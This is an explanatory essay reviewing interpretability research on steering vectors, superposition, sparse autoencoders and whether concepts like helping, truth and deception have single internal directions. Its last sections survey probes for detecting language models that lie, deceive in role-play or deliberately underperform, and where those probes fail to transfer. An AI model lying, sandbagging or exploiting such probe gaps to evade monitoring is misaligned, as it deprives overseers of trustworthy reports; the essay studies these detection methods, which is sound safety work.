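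In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) filtered the activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into features and amplified those that best separated the two sets of examples. This raised steering's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 16 percentage points. The filter removes features that vary at random, but it would amplify MENTION first, because in the example above MENTION separates the two sets better than BENEFIT does.

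### More features than dimensions

So far, each candidate has had a direction perpendicular to all the others. That can't hold for a large world model, because a space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. A layer with 4,096 units could give perpendicular directions to only 4,096 features, but Byrnes expects a world model to have millions of entries. A network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap, which is known as *superposition*.

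In 2018 Arora and colleagues described an early clue, the mixture of senses in words such as "tie". In 2022 a team at Anthropic studied the idea in "toy models", small networks that had to compress many features into a few units and then recover them. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had units. In some cases they spaced the features' directions about as evenly as possible.

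Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colour. Suppose a network with two units needs to represent red, green and blue. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. Each point corresponds to exactly one colour as long as no colour contains more than two of the three. If all three can be present, different colours can share a point. For example, a dark red with a strength of 1/3 lands on the same point as a salmon pink made from full red, 2/3 green and 2/3 blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few features are active at any moment.

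Overlapping features interfere with one another. Reading BENEFIT from an activation gives BENEFIT's true strength plus, for every other active feature, that feature's strength multiplied by its overlap with BENEFIT. (For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them.) Suppose BENEFIT and THANKS overlap by 0.2, and a crowd warmly thanks a fraud who helped no one, so THANKS has strength 5 and BENEFIT has strength 0. The reading for BENEFIT is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as if someone had benefited and nobody had been thanked.

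A classical condition gives the amount of overlap at which features can still be told apart. Suppose that at most K features are active, each with a strength of 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ in either direction. In the worst case, a feature that is off picks up μ from each of the K active ones and reads Kμ. A feature that is on can lose μ to each of the other K − 1 and read 1 − (K − 1)μ. A cut-off can always separate the two if

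Kμ < 1 − (K − 1)μ, which is the same as μ < 1/(2K − 1)

For K = 5, the overlap has to be below 1/9, or about 0.11. If it is 0.1, a feature that is off reads at most 0.5 and one that is on reads at least 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.55 works. If the overlap is 0.2, a feature that is off can read 1 and one that is on can read 0.2.

The condition is often stricter than it needs to be, because it has to cover the worst possible combination of active features and most combinations are much easier. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that it is exact when the directions are spread as evenly as possible and outnumber the dimensions by at least two. In one of their examples, with 50 directions in 25 dimensions and overlaps of 1/7, the condition guarantees success with only three active features. Yet they show a case with six active features in which a simple cut-off identifies all six correctly. The number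 of active features that a network can handle grows roughly with the square root of d in the worst case, but almost in proportion to d for random combinations.

The result for random combinations assumes that features switch on independently, but BENEFIT, COMPLIANCE and THANKS tend to appear in the same scenes. If related features also have similar directions, the largest overlaps will be between the features that are most often active together. Engineers' ability to separate the four candidates may therefore be closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

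Superposition also makes balancing less effective. Suppose BENEFIT and MENTION overlap by 0.2 and the other candidates are still perpendicular. Balancing removes MENTION from the sum, but the 0.6 of BENEFIT still contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 along MENTION's direction. Dividing by the sum's length of 0.88 gives a cosine of about 0.14, where the table had 0. The teacher's grammar lesson therefore gets a small score even though the engineers balanced the scenes perfectly.

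Working out what a difference vector contains also becomes harder. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the difference between two representations as the same kind of sum, Σ Δaᵢdᵢ. They prove that if there are more concepts than dimensions, many different combinations of Δaᵢ give the same vector, just as dark red and salmon pink share a point. Sparsity can resolve this ambiguity for a single activation, but it may not for a difference between averages, because hundreds of scenes bring in many features and most will differ at least slightly between the two sets of scenes.

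Gao and colleagues also tested whether two inputs with similar difference vectors respond similarly to steering, as they would if the difference vector determined how steering works. For 100 concepts, they compared the similarity of the vectors with the strength of steering needed before the concept appeared. In the language model Gemma-2B-IT, the correlation was practically zero (−0.034).

### Different vectors with the same effect

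Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if steering an AI with a direction makes it more helpful, we can't conclude that the direction represents helping, because infinitely many other directions may have the same effect.

Their argument uses some linear algebra. When a vector v changes an activation slightly, the outputs change by approximately Jv, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each unit. There may be a vector v₀ that has no effect on the outputs, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

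J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. All the vectors like v₀ make up the *null space* of J. In a simple case, the outputs depend only on the first two of three units. Steering with (0.6, 0.8, 0) then does exactly the same as steering with (0.6, 0.8, 5), and no test of the outputs can tell which of them is "the" direction for helping.

The algebra is sound, but only for small changes, where the approximation holds. It also requires a null space, and J is different for every input. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used only about 60 of its 4,096 dimensions, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used 116 to 139 of its 2,048. However, pushing an activation in a direction in which it rarely varies could still strongly affect the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge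 that they did not verify that these rarely used directions are the same as those in the null space.

They then tested the idea on both models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a vector v as the difference in average activations over 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the models on 100 new prompts, with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and used other models to grade the trait in the outputs. They compared the two sets of grades using Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and no trait was above 0.19.

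Small gaps like these are impressive only if v has a large effect on its own. If v barely changes politeness, v plus something else will probably barely change it too. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but none of their tables compares trait grades with and without steering, and several of their other results give reason to doubt it.

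A different method for finding vectors takes the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, this vector had a cosine of −0.54 with v, so it pointed partly opposite to v, yet d between their effects was only 0.19. Both vectors might work through some shared component, but a simpler explanation is that neither had much effect. The sign of the second method's vector is also arbitrary, so the method could equally well have returned the reverse of each vector. Yet the effects were similar for all ten combinations of trait and model, with d never above 0.26. If the vectors had strong effects, every sign would have had to come out right by chance, unless the researchers chose the signs to match.

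The models' raw scores for possible next words also cast doubt on the null space as the explanation. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector moved them slightly more than v had. The perpendicular vectors were not in the null space, since they changed the outputs about as much as v did.

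Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more than adding a perpendicular one. But we would expect this from the geometry. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart, so replacing one with the other is a bigger change than adding the other to it. If the outputs responded equally to every direction, adding would have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. The measured ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

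In a further test with prompts like those used to make the vectors, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is far from negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy grading of these two traits, but more noise would normally make d smaller, because d is the difference in average grades divided by their spread. The experiments show that adding a random vector often leaves a trait's grade roughly unchanged, but they are weak evidence that different vectors can produce the same strong effect.

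Whatever those experiments show, two vectors with the same effect need not represent two concepts. Suppose the outputs depend only on the first of two units. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both add 1 to the first unit, so they have the same effect. An engineer who counted directions would find two concepts, though only one component affects the outputs.

Reading has a similar problem. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to detect when a language model was arguing for a wrong answer. After finding a direction that encoded deception, they removed it from the activations and looked for another, repeating the process. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. These aren't necessarily separate concepts of deception, because a single concept could be spread over many directions,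 or each new probe could have found something else that tends to accompany deception. If engineers did this with "helping", the first probe might find MENTION and the next might find THANKS.

The difference between steering and reading matters a lot for Byrnes's plan, because engineers who reward a concept use its direction to score the thoughts the AI already has, rather than adding the direction to them. If a thought has the activation (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) gives it a score of 1 + 1 = 2, while (1, −1) gives it 1 − 1 = 0. So although the two vectors are interchangeable for steering, using them for reward would teach the AI to want different things.

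## Broad and narrow versions of a concept

Boxo and colleagues found their directions for deception one at a time, which left them with no account of how the directions fit together. A more systematic approach is to break activations into a long list of features all at once, then search the list for "helping". But researchers choose the length of the list, and that affects whether they find one broad feature for helping, several narrow ones, or a broad one that misses some cases.

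### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list. An encoder calculates a strength for every feature, and most of these strengths are zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

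Training adjusts both parts to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. If x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version and the f's are the strengths of the m features on the list, a common form is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ across all units. The second penalizes active features, with a weight λ that researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every activation, and few of them would mean anything to a person. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A *Top-K* autoencoder keeps only the K strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

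Suppose a model has two units, and a picture of a blue square gives the activation (2, 2). The list contains BLUE, with direction (1, 0), and SQUARE, with direction (0, 1), and λ is 0.5. Using BLUE alone rebuilds (2, 0). The error is then 2² = 4 and the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the loss is 5. Using both features leaves no error and a penalty of 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2, so the loss falls to 2.

Researchers choose the length of the feature list before training, because the loss doesn't determine it. A longer list generally rebuilds activations more accurately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features. The average error fell from 2.72 with the shortest list to 1.14 with the longest, although the number of features active at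 once stayed between about 35 and 44. The error was still falling at the longest list they tried, so it doesn't identify a natural length.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

A short list of features may have one for punctuation in general, while a longer list may instead have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In an early example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a longer list, one of which responded to the digits.

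In *feature absorption*, the broad feature remains but has exceptions. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" and "small" because features for those particular words are active instead. Similarly, a feature for female names might respond to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily".

*Composition* means that a feature for a combination replaces the features for its parts. If BLUE SQUARE, with direction (0.71, 0.71), is added to the list above, a strength of 2.83 rebuilds (2, 2) almost exactly. The penalty is 0.5 × 2.83 = 1.41, compared with 2 for using BLUE and SQUARE. With three colours and three shapes, a short list might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A longer list might have nine, one for each coloured shape, and no feature for blue in general.

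Absorption can arise from the same arithmetic. Suppose a scene of medical help has strength 3 along a broad direction for helping and strength 4 along a perpendicular direction specific to medicine. Two separate features need a total strength of 7. A single feature that points along the mixture, (0.6, 0.8), needs 5, so the penalty is lower when that feature replaces both and the broad feature stays inactive. Jin and colleagues prove that the usual penalty favours such mixtures whenever they rebuild the activation equally well. A Top-K limit also favours them, because the mixture takes up one of the K places and the separate features take up two.

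Any of these could make a reward for "helping" go to the wrong behavior. Suppose the engineers want to reward BENEFIT, so they choose a feature from the list and give 10 points whenever it is active. The feature they chose may represent a different concept.

| Scene | BENEFIT, intact | "Practical help", after splitting | "Help, except medical", after absorption | "Help that earns thanks", after composition |
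| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A woman carries her neighbour's shopping upstairs and he thanks her | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A nurse turns an unconscious patient | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A man hugs a friend who is crying too hard to speak | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Absorption is probably the hardest to notice. Engineers could test the feature on shopping, ladders, lost tourists and crying friends, get the right answer every time, and conclude that they had found BENEFIT. This reward would then give the AI no reason to bandage a wound, and if the AI had to choose between the two tasks, it would carry someone's shopping past the injured person. With composition, the AI would learn to prefer people who are likely to express gratitude, much as it would if the engineers had rewarded THANKS.

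### Looking for a complete and indivisible list

Earlier researchers had suggested that a long enough list might contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that none of its features can be divided into smaller ones. They tested for completeness and atomicity.

The researchers tested completeness with a method called *stitching*. They added a feature from a longer list to an autoencoder with a shorter list and checked whether the error fell. If it did, the shorter list had been missing something. If the error rose, the shorter list already had that information and the combined autoencoder was counting it twice, so they removed the similar old features when they added the new one.

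There are far too many combinations to try, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by direction, treating a feature as new if its cosine with every feature on the shorter list was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features on their second-shortest list, 657 were new compared with the shortest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest features on the shortest list was only about 0.3. Adding all the new features reduced the shortest list's error by almost 10%. They found the same pattern in a second model, Gemma 2 2B, with a cut-off of 0.4.

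The other features resembled ones already on the shorter list. Some were narrower versions of a single feature on that list, as splitting would produce. Others were close to several features on it, which suggested composition.

Leask and colleagues tested whether those features could be broken down further by training a second autoencoder, a *meta-autoencoder*, on the directions of 49,152 features. It had 2,304 features of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke down the direction for the Android operating system into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

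These parts carry information about the whole. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts' directions were also similar to those of features from ordinary autoencoders with lists of about the same length. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single length gives a unique, complete and atomic list, and advised researchers to try several lengths and use whichever suits the task.

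The evidence is strong that short lists are incomplete, but weaker that features on long lists can be divided, because the meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in their directions. For example, "famous", "German" and "scientist" together don't identify Einstein, and whatever does may be in the other 45%. Researchers chose the meta-autoencoder's length and sparsity limit too, so there is no more reason to think its parts are basic than to think the original features are. The study covered two language models and didn't include the longest lists that other researchers have trained.

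Engineers can therefore get different answers from two sound searches. A search of 3,000 features might find BENEFIT, while a search of 50,000 might find only particular kinds of benefit. Neither list would be wrong, and engineers could not use the error to choose between them.

### Matching features to units of meaning

A better autoencoder might still find features that correspond to human concepts. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues describe what a good list of features should look like and design an autoencoder to produce one. They call these features *atoms* and judge them by fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variation in activations that the atoms can reconstruct. Stability measures how close the atoms come to meeting the classical condition for telling overlapping features apart, μ < 1/(2K − 1). Despite its name, it doesn't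 measure whether a second training run would find the same atoms.

In their autoencoder, strengths can be negative as well as positive, and any strength that doesn't pass a learned threshold becomes zero. The autoencoder's average stability was above 98% in all eight combinations of model and data they tested, compared with 30% to 54% for Top-K autoencoders with 50 active features. Some of this gap comes from using 50 active features. With 20, the Top-K autoencoder's stability on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% to 85%, although its fidelity fell from 89% to 80%.

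Atoms can still be confused with each other when stability is very high, because the measure excludes the pairs that overlap most. For one model, each list had about 147,000 atoms, or almost 11 billion pairs, and stability averaged 99.82%. The remaining 0.18% is roughly 20 million pairs that may overlap too much. Related concepts such as BENEFIT and THANKS could easily be among them.

Hu and colleagues compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe the meanings of words using a fixed stock of basic units called *sememes*. "Morning", "bacteria" and "Malawi" are all sememes. For each one, the researchers listed the HowNet entries that carry it, and for each atom they listed the entries that activate it. They then scored the match between the two lists with a measure called F1:

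F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the atom's entries that carry the sememe. Recall (R) is the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom. A perfect match scores 1.

In a search of every layer of three language models, a single atom was enough for only about 1% of the 2,135 sememes tested. The best single atoms had an average F1 of 0.31 to 0.35, mainly because they covered only about a quarter of the sememe's entries. Combinations of atoms averaged 0.78 to 0.82. Most sememes took more than six atoms, and the average was between 54 and 62.

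But Hu and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same words. Their search repeatedly added whichever atom raised F1 the most, up to 800 atoms, and stopped when no atom raised it further. They also chose the search settings by average F1 on these words. Adding atoms this way can raise the score even if the atoms have nothing to do with the concept.

Suppose a sememe has ten entries, and each of ten atoms responds to one of those entries and a different unrelated word. Each atom has a precision of 0.5, which was high enough to enter the search. Together, the atoms cover all ten entries and ten wrong ones, so the combination has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, although no atom represents any part of the meaning. In the smallest of the three models, the search had nearly four million atoms across 26 layers to draw on, so it had many chances to find accidental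 matches. The combination for "bacteria" in that model used 109 atoms and also covered "game theory" and "state funeral".

Hu and colleagues checked their search by testing whether combinations spread over more layers scored higher, and found that they did not. This is weak evidence about the number of atoms, and the average score kept rising as they raised the limit on that number, though more and more slowly. A better check would be to choose the atoms using half of a sememe's entries and score them on the other half.

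So the study doesn't establish that atoms combine to form human concepts, or that a typical concept needs 50 or 60 of them. The result for single atoms is more convincing, because their score was low even though picking the best match out of millions should have inflated it too. Gaps in HowNet explain some of the mismatch (the atoms for "Malawi" also covered "kwacha", the country's currency, which the experts had not labelled), but probably not most of it. Engineers shouldn't count on finding one feature that covers what people call helping and nothing else.

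### Keeping broad and narrow features together

Other researchers have changed the training so that a list can keep a broad feature alongside its narrow versions. Jin and colleagues think broad features get split because the usual penalty is calculated for one input at a time. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in each of four scenes. One feature could cover all four, or two features could cover two scenes each. The strengths add up to 4 either way, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split.

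The method adds a second penalty for each feature, equal to the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across many inputs. One feature covering all four scenes gets a penalty of √4 = 2, while two features covering two scenes each get a total of √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83, so the single feature now has the lower penalty. To avoid merging everything, the method compares each feature only with the one whose direction is most similar, and the penalty shrinks to zero if the two are perpendicular.

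On Gemma-2-2B, with a list of 65,536 features, this gave less splitting and less absorption than other methods that rebuilt activations equally well. The reduction in absorption also appeared across five training runs and in two models with 8 billion parameters. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, in which shorter portions of the list must also rebuild the activation on their own, had even less of both but were less accurate.

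Jin and colleagues also prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a certain condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they examined. With typical values from those cases, their formula implies that the penalty stops reducing absorption when about a tenth of the broad feature's signal is still in the narrow one. They acknowledge that the method can also merge features that should stay separate. For example, it might merge BENEFIT and THANKS if their directions are similar.

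*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the list of features by giving each narrow feature a broader parent and letting it be active only when that parent is. In tests on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 features, it had about as little splitting and absorption as a Matryoshka autoencoder and rebuilt activations more accurately. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases.

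Two features can be active together without one being a kind of the other. Cao and colleagues found that a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. So they also require the broader feature's direction to help reconstruct the narrower concept. More pairs of features met both requirements in their tree-structured autoencoder than in the others they tried, but some pairs still failed, and many of the tree's features were never active.

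A tree would prevent the gap for medical help in one way, because MEDICAL HELP could not be active without BENEFIT. But if BENEFIT fails to respond to the nurse, the same rule spreads the mistake by setting MEDICAL HELP to zero, and engineers searching the narrow features for what they had missed would not find it.

### Does the model split the concept, or does the tool?

If the AI has one broad representation of helping and the autoencoder has split it, engineers can use a better tool to find it. But if the AI itself uses separate representations for different kinds of help, no autoencoder will find a single one that the AI relies on.

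Much of the splitting seems to come from the tool. Leask and colleagues got different features from the same layer of the same model by changing only the length of the list. The proof by Jin and colleagues also shows that absorption can occur even if the model has a clean, broad direction. In the earlier example, the scene of medical help had the activation (3, 4), and the broad feature was inactive because a mixed one had taken its place. Multiplying the activation by the broad direction, (1, 0), still gives 3. Engineers could avoid this gap by scoring thoughts with the direction instead of the strength the autoencoder assigned, though they would pick up interference from any other feature that overlaps with the direction.

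Something like this happens in real autoencoders. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, using groups of words that start with the same letters. When a broad feature in a Top-K autoencoder missed a word, its strength was usually above zero, but K other features were stronger. In autoencoders with more features active at once, the chance that a broad feature was active along with its narrower version rose from 0.41 to 0.99, but at the upper end the features had also begun to cover unrelated things.

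The number of features that a concept seems to need also depends on the type of autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues looked for 15 categories of photographs and restaurant-style reviews, counting an input as a match only if all the chosen features were active. In autoencoders with the ordinary penalty, several features together gave the best match for 13 of the categories. When they included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K feature gave the best match for 12.

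Some of the mismatch may still come from the model itself. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the words starting with it. Only 5% of these features matched their letter well. The one for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it was closer to "B near the start". One feature for S missed 682 pieces of text that it should have covered, and 306 of them activated a feature for "st" that also responded to "estanding". These two features seem to represent overlapping concepts that people have no words for, rather than a broad concept and a narrower one within it that takes some of its cases.

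The same thing happened with pairs in which one category contains the other, such as words starting with "s" and words starting with "st". The matching features kept that relationship in only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs, and in 39% both categories led to the same feature. A different rule for choosing features might give better figures, but they would have to be much better to recover the human hierarchy.

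It remains unclear whether "B near the start" is a concept that Gemma uses or one that the autoencoders made. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a close counterpart in another list of the same length, so the features are not random. But two autoencoders with the same penalty could agree because they share a bias. Zhang and colleagues also found that autoencoders produced apparent parent and child features from artificial data whose labels had no hierarchy.

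Engineers could get some evidence without an autoencoder by training a probe on scenes of practical help and testing it on scenes of comforting and nursing, with all the scenes balanced for thanks, requests and talk of help. If the probe also works on the comforting and nursing scenes, the AI's activations contain something that the different kinds of help share, whatever features an autoencoder finds. If probes trained on each kind of help fail on the others, the AI may have no single representation of helping for engineers to reward.

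## One concept represented separately in different situations

Suppose a probe trained on scenes of help in people's homes fails on the same acts in an office. The AI may recognise help in both places but use different activity to represent it in each. This would be *fragmentation*, in which separate pieces represent one human concept in different situations and no shared piece covers them all.

Feature splitting usually divides a concept into kinds, such as practical help and comforting, and the model may still have a broad direction for the whole concept that the feature list has missed. Fragments instead differ by circumstances that shouldn't matter to the concept, such as the place, the language, the wording of a question or who is acting.

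Suppose the AI has separate concepts for HOME HELP and OFFICE HELP, and the engineers collected all their scenes from family films. They reward only HOME HELP, and the AI passes every test set in a kitchen or a garden. In an office, it has no reason to pick up a colleague's dropped papers, although it could describe doing so as helpful.

### How training could leave a concept in pieces

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output but are very different inside. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Recording one unit's value at each pixel also gives an image, which shows what that unit does.

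One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors with no fixed target picked their favourites from a set of 15 pictures, and an algorithm varied the networks that drew them. The researchers trained a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to copy the skull. They used the conventional method of making many small adjustments that reduce the error. The two skulls look identical.

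In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units handle the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final picture. When the researchers changed one weight at a time in the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry.

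Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's arrangement a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because disconnected pieces hold the same knowledge, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. The difference between the networks remained when the researchers tried other combinations of units, which could reveal tidy features spread over many units that looking at single units would miss. It also remained when they changed weights in random directions.

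"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" suggests that the order of learning affects whether a network represents two halves of a picture together or separately. It compares two networks that draw the same symmetrical skull. One was evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones to develop further. Its ancestors drew symmetrical images long before they drew faces, so later changes tended to affect both sides. The other network was trained to reproduce the finished skull. It had to fit both sides at once and could reduce its error on each separately. Once both sides were right, no error was left to push the network towards representing them together. An AI might learn about helping in the same way if it met family films and call-centre recordings at the same time. It could form a separate set of associations for each setting, both good enough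 to predict what happens next.

The experiment shows that fragmentation can occur, but not how common it is. A network that draws only one skull gains little from a general rule about skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two sides, though it might instead produce more pieces.

Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have had separate procedures for counting stationery and animals, or a single procedure that the animal words disrupted. GPT-4 gets both right, but as the trained skull shows, correct answers don't prove that the pieces have merged.

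Kumar and colleagues also suggest that people avoid some of this by learning simple things first, ignoring what they aren't ready for, and reorganising what they know. If a brain-like AI did the same, evidence from conventional networks would overstate the problem for it.

### Does truth have one direction?

Most of the evidence on abstract concepts comes from probes for truth and deception. Researchers train a probe in one setting and test it in another. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores well below 0.5 tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

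In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model's own answer was correct. They used seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well between some of the general-knowledge sets but poorly to or from biology and arithmetic. A probe trained on six sets and tested on the seventh did much worse than one trained on the seventh. They concluded that models have several "geometries of truth", each specific to a type of task.

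Part of their case is that the cosines between the probes' directions were mostly below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because the activations in their main experiments had 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore be a substantial resemblance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines for three other question sets in five models, none above 0.31 and most below 0.17.

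Two probes can read the same thing even if their cosine is low. Suppose one probe has the weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the second unit has the same value in every example, both probes rank the examples in the same order.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore used a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary:

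weighted cosine of u and v = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ is a table of how the units vary, alone and together, over the test examples. For the two probes above, the weighted cosine is 1. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The 98% is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. Still, the result weakens the argument that separate directions mean separate concepts of truth.

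Another difficulty is that Azizian and colleagues measured correctness. A model can be wrong without any internal sign of it, and the signs of a wrong answer in arithmetic may have little to do with those in biology. By contrast, Ying and colleagues mostly used statements written to be true or false. Their probes scored above 0.95 within each of five types of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

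The same probes scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the settings together, it did well on each of them. They argue that a shared direction for truth exists and that probes trained in a single setting can miss it.

However, a probe can work in several settings without finding anything they share. Suppose help at home activates only the first of three units, help in an office only the second, and help in a hospital only the third. A probe trained on homes and offices could learn the weights (1, 1, 0) and detect help in both. It would look like a general probe for helping, but it would only be adding two separate detectors together, and it would miss help in hospitals. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all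 seven of their question sets did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their shared directions may be combinations of narrower ones. Transfer to a setting not used in training is better evidence of a shared component, and they found such transfer among the five types of truth. After removing the most general directions from the activations, they also found directions that still identified truth in one setting but performed near chance elsewhere. Most likely, then, some directions cover many settings, some cover a few and some cover only one.

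Further training can change the mixture. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama before it was trained as a chatbot, and 0.62 afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Byrnes's AI would keep learning after the engineers had chosen their candidate, so a piece that at first covered helping in most situations might later cover fewer.

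### Probes for deception

Deception is more like helping than truth is, because deception and helping both depend on what someone is trying to do. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model playing deceptive roles. They tested it on two sets of responses about insider trading and one in which the model deliberately did badly on a task. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a generic probe on a model given the same factual statements with instructions to pretend to be honest or deceptive, and tested it on ten datasets. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play and statements that contradict the model's apparent beliefs.

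| Study | Trained and tested in the same setting | Trained in a different setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets | 0.69 on average |
| Sachin Kumar | at least 0.98 | 0.15 to 0.87 |

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote training instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.80. They recommend that developers decide which type of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

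These gaps could mean that models represent deception separately in different situations, or that the probes learned something that accompanied deception in their training examples, as the evaluation probe learned the format of a test. Sachin Kumar's results point to the second explanation. In the set of factual questions, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe detected these just as well as the real lies, so it was probably responding to the instruction. If so, its failure elsewhere is little evidence about whether the model has a single representation of deception.

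Some scores are also too low for the fragments to be unrelated, since unrelated fragments should give about 0.5. In one such case, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, probably because it had learned to detect truth to some extent, but with the labels reversed.

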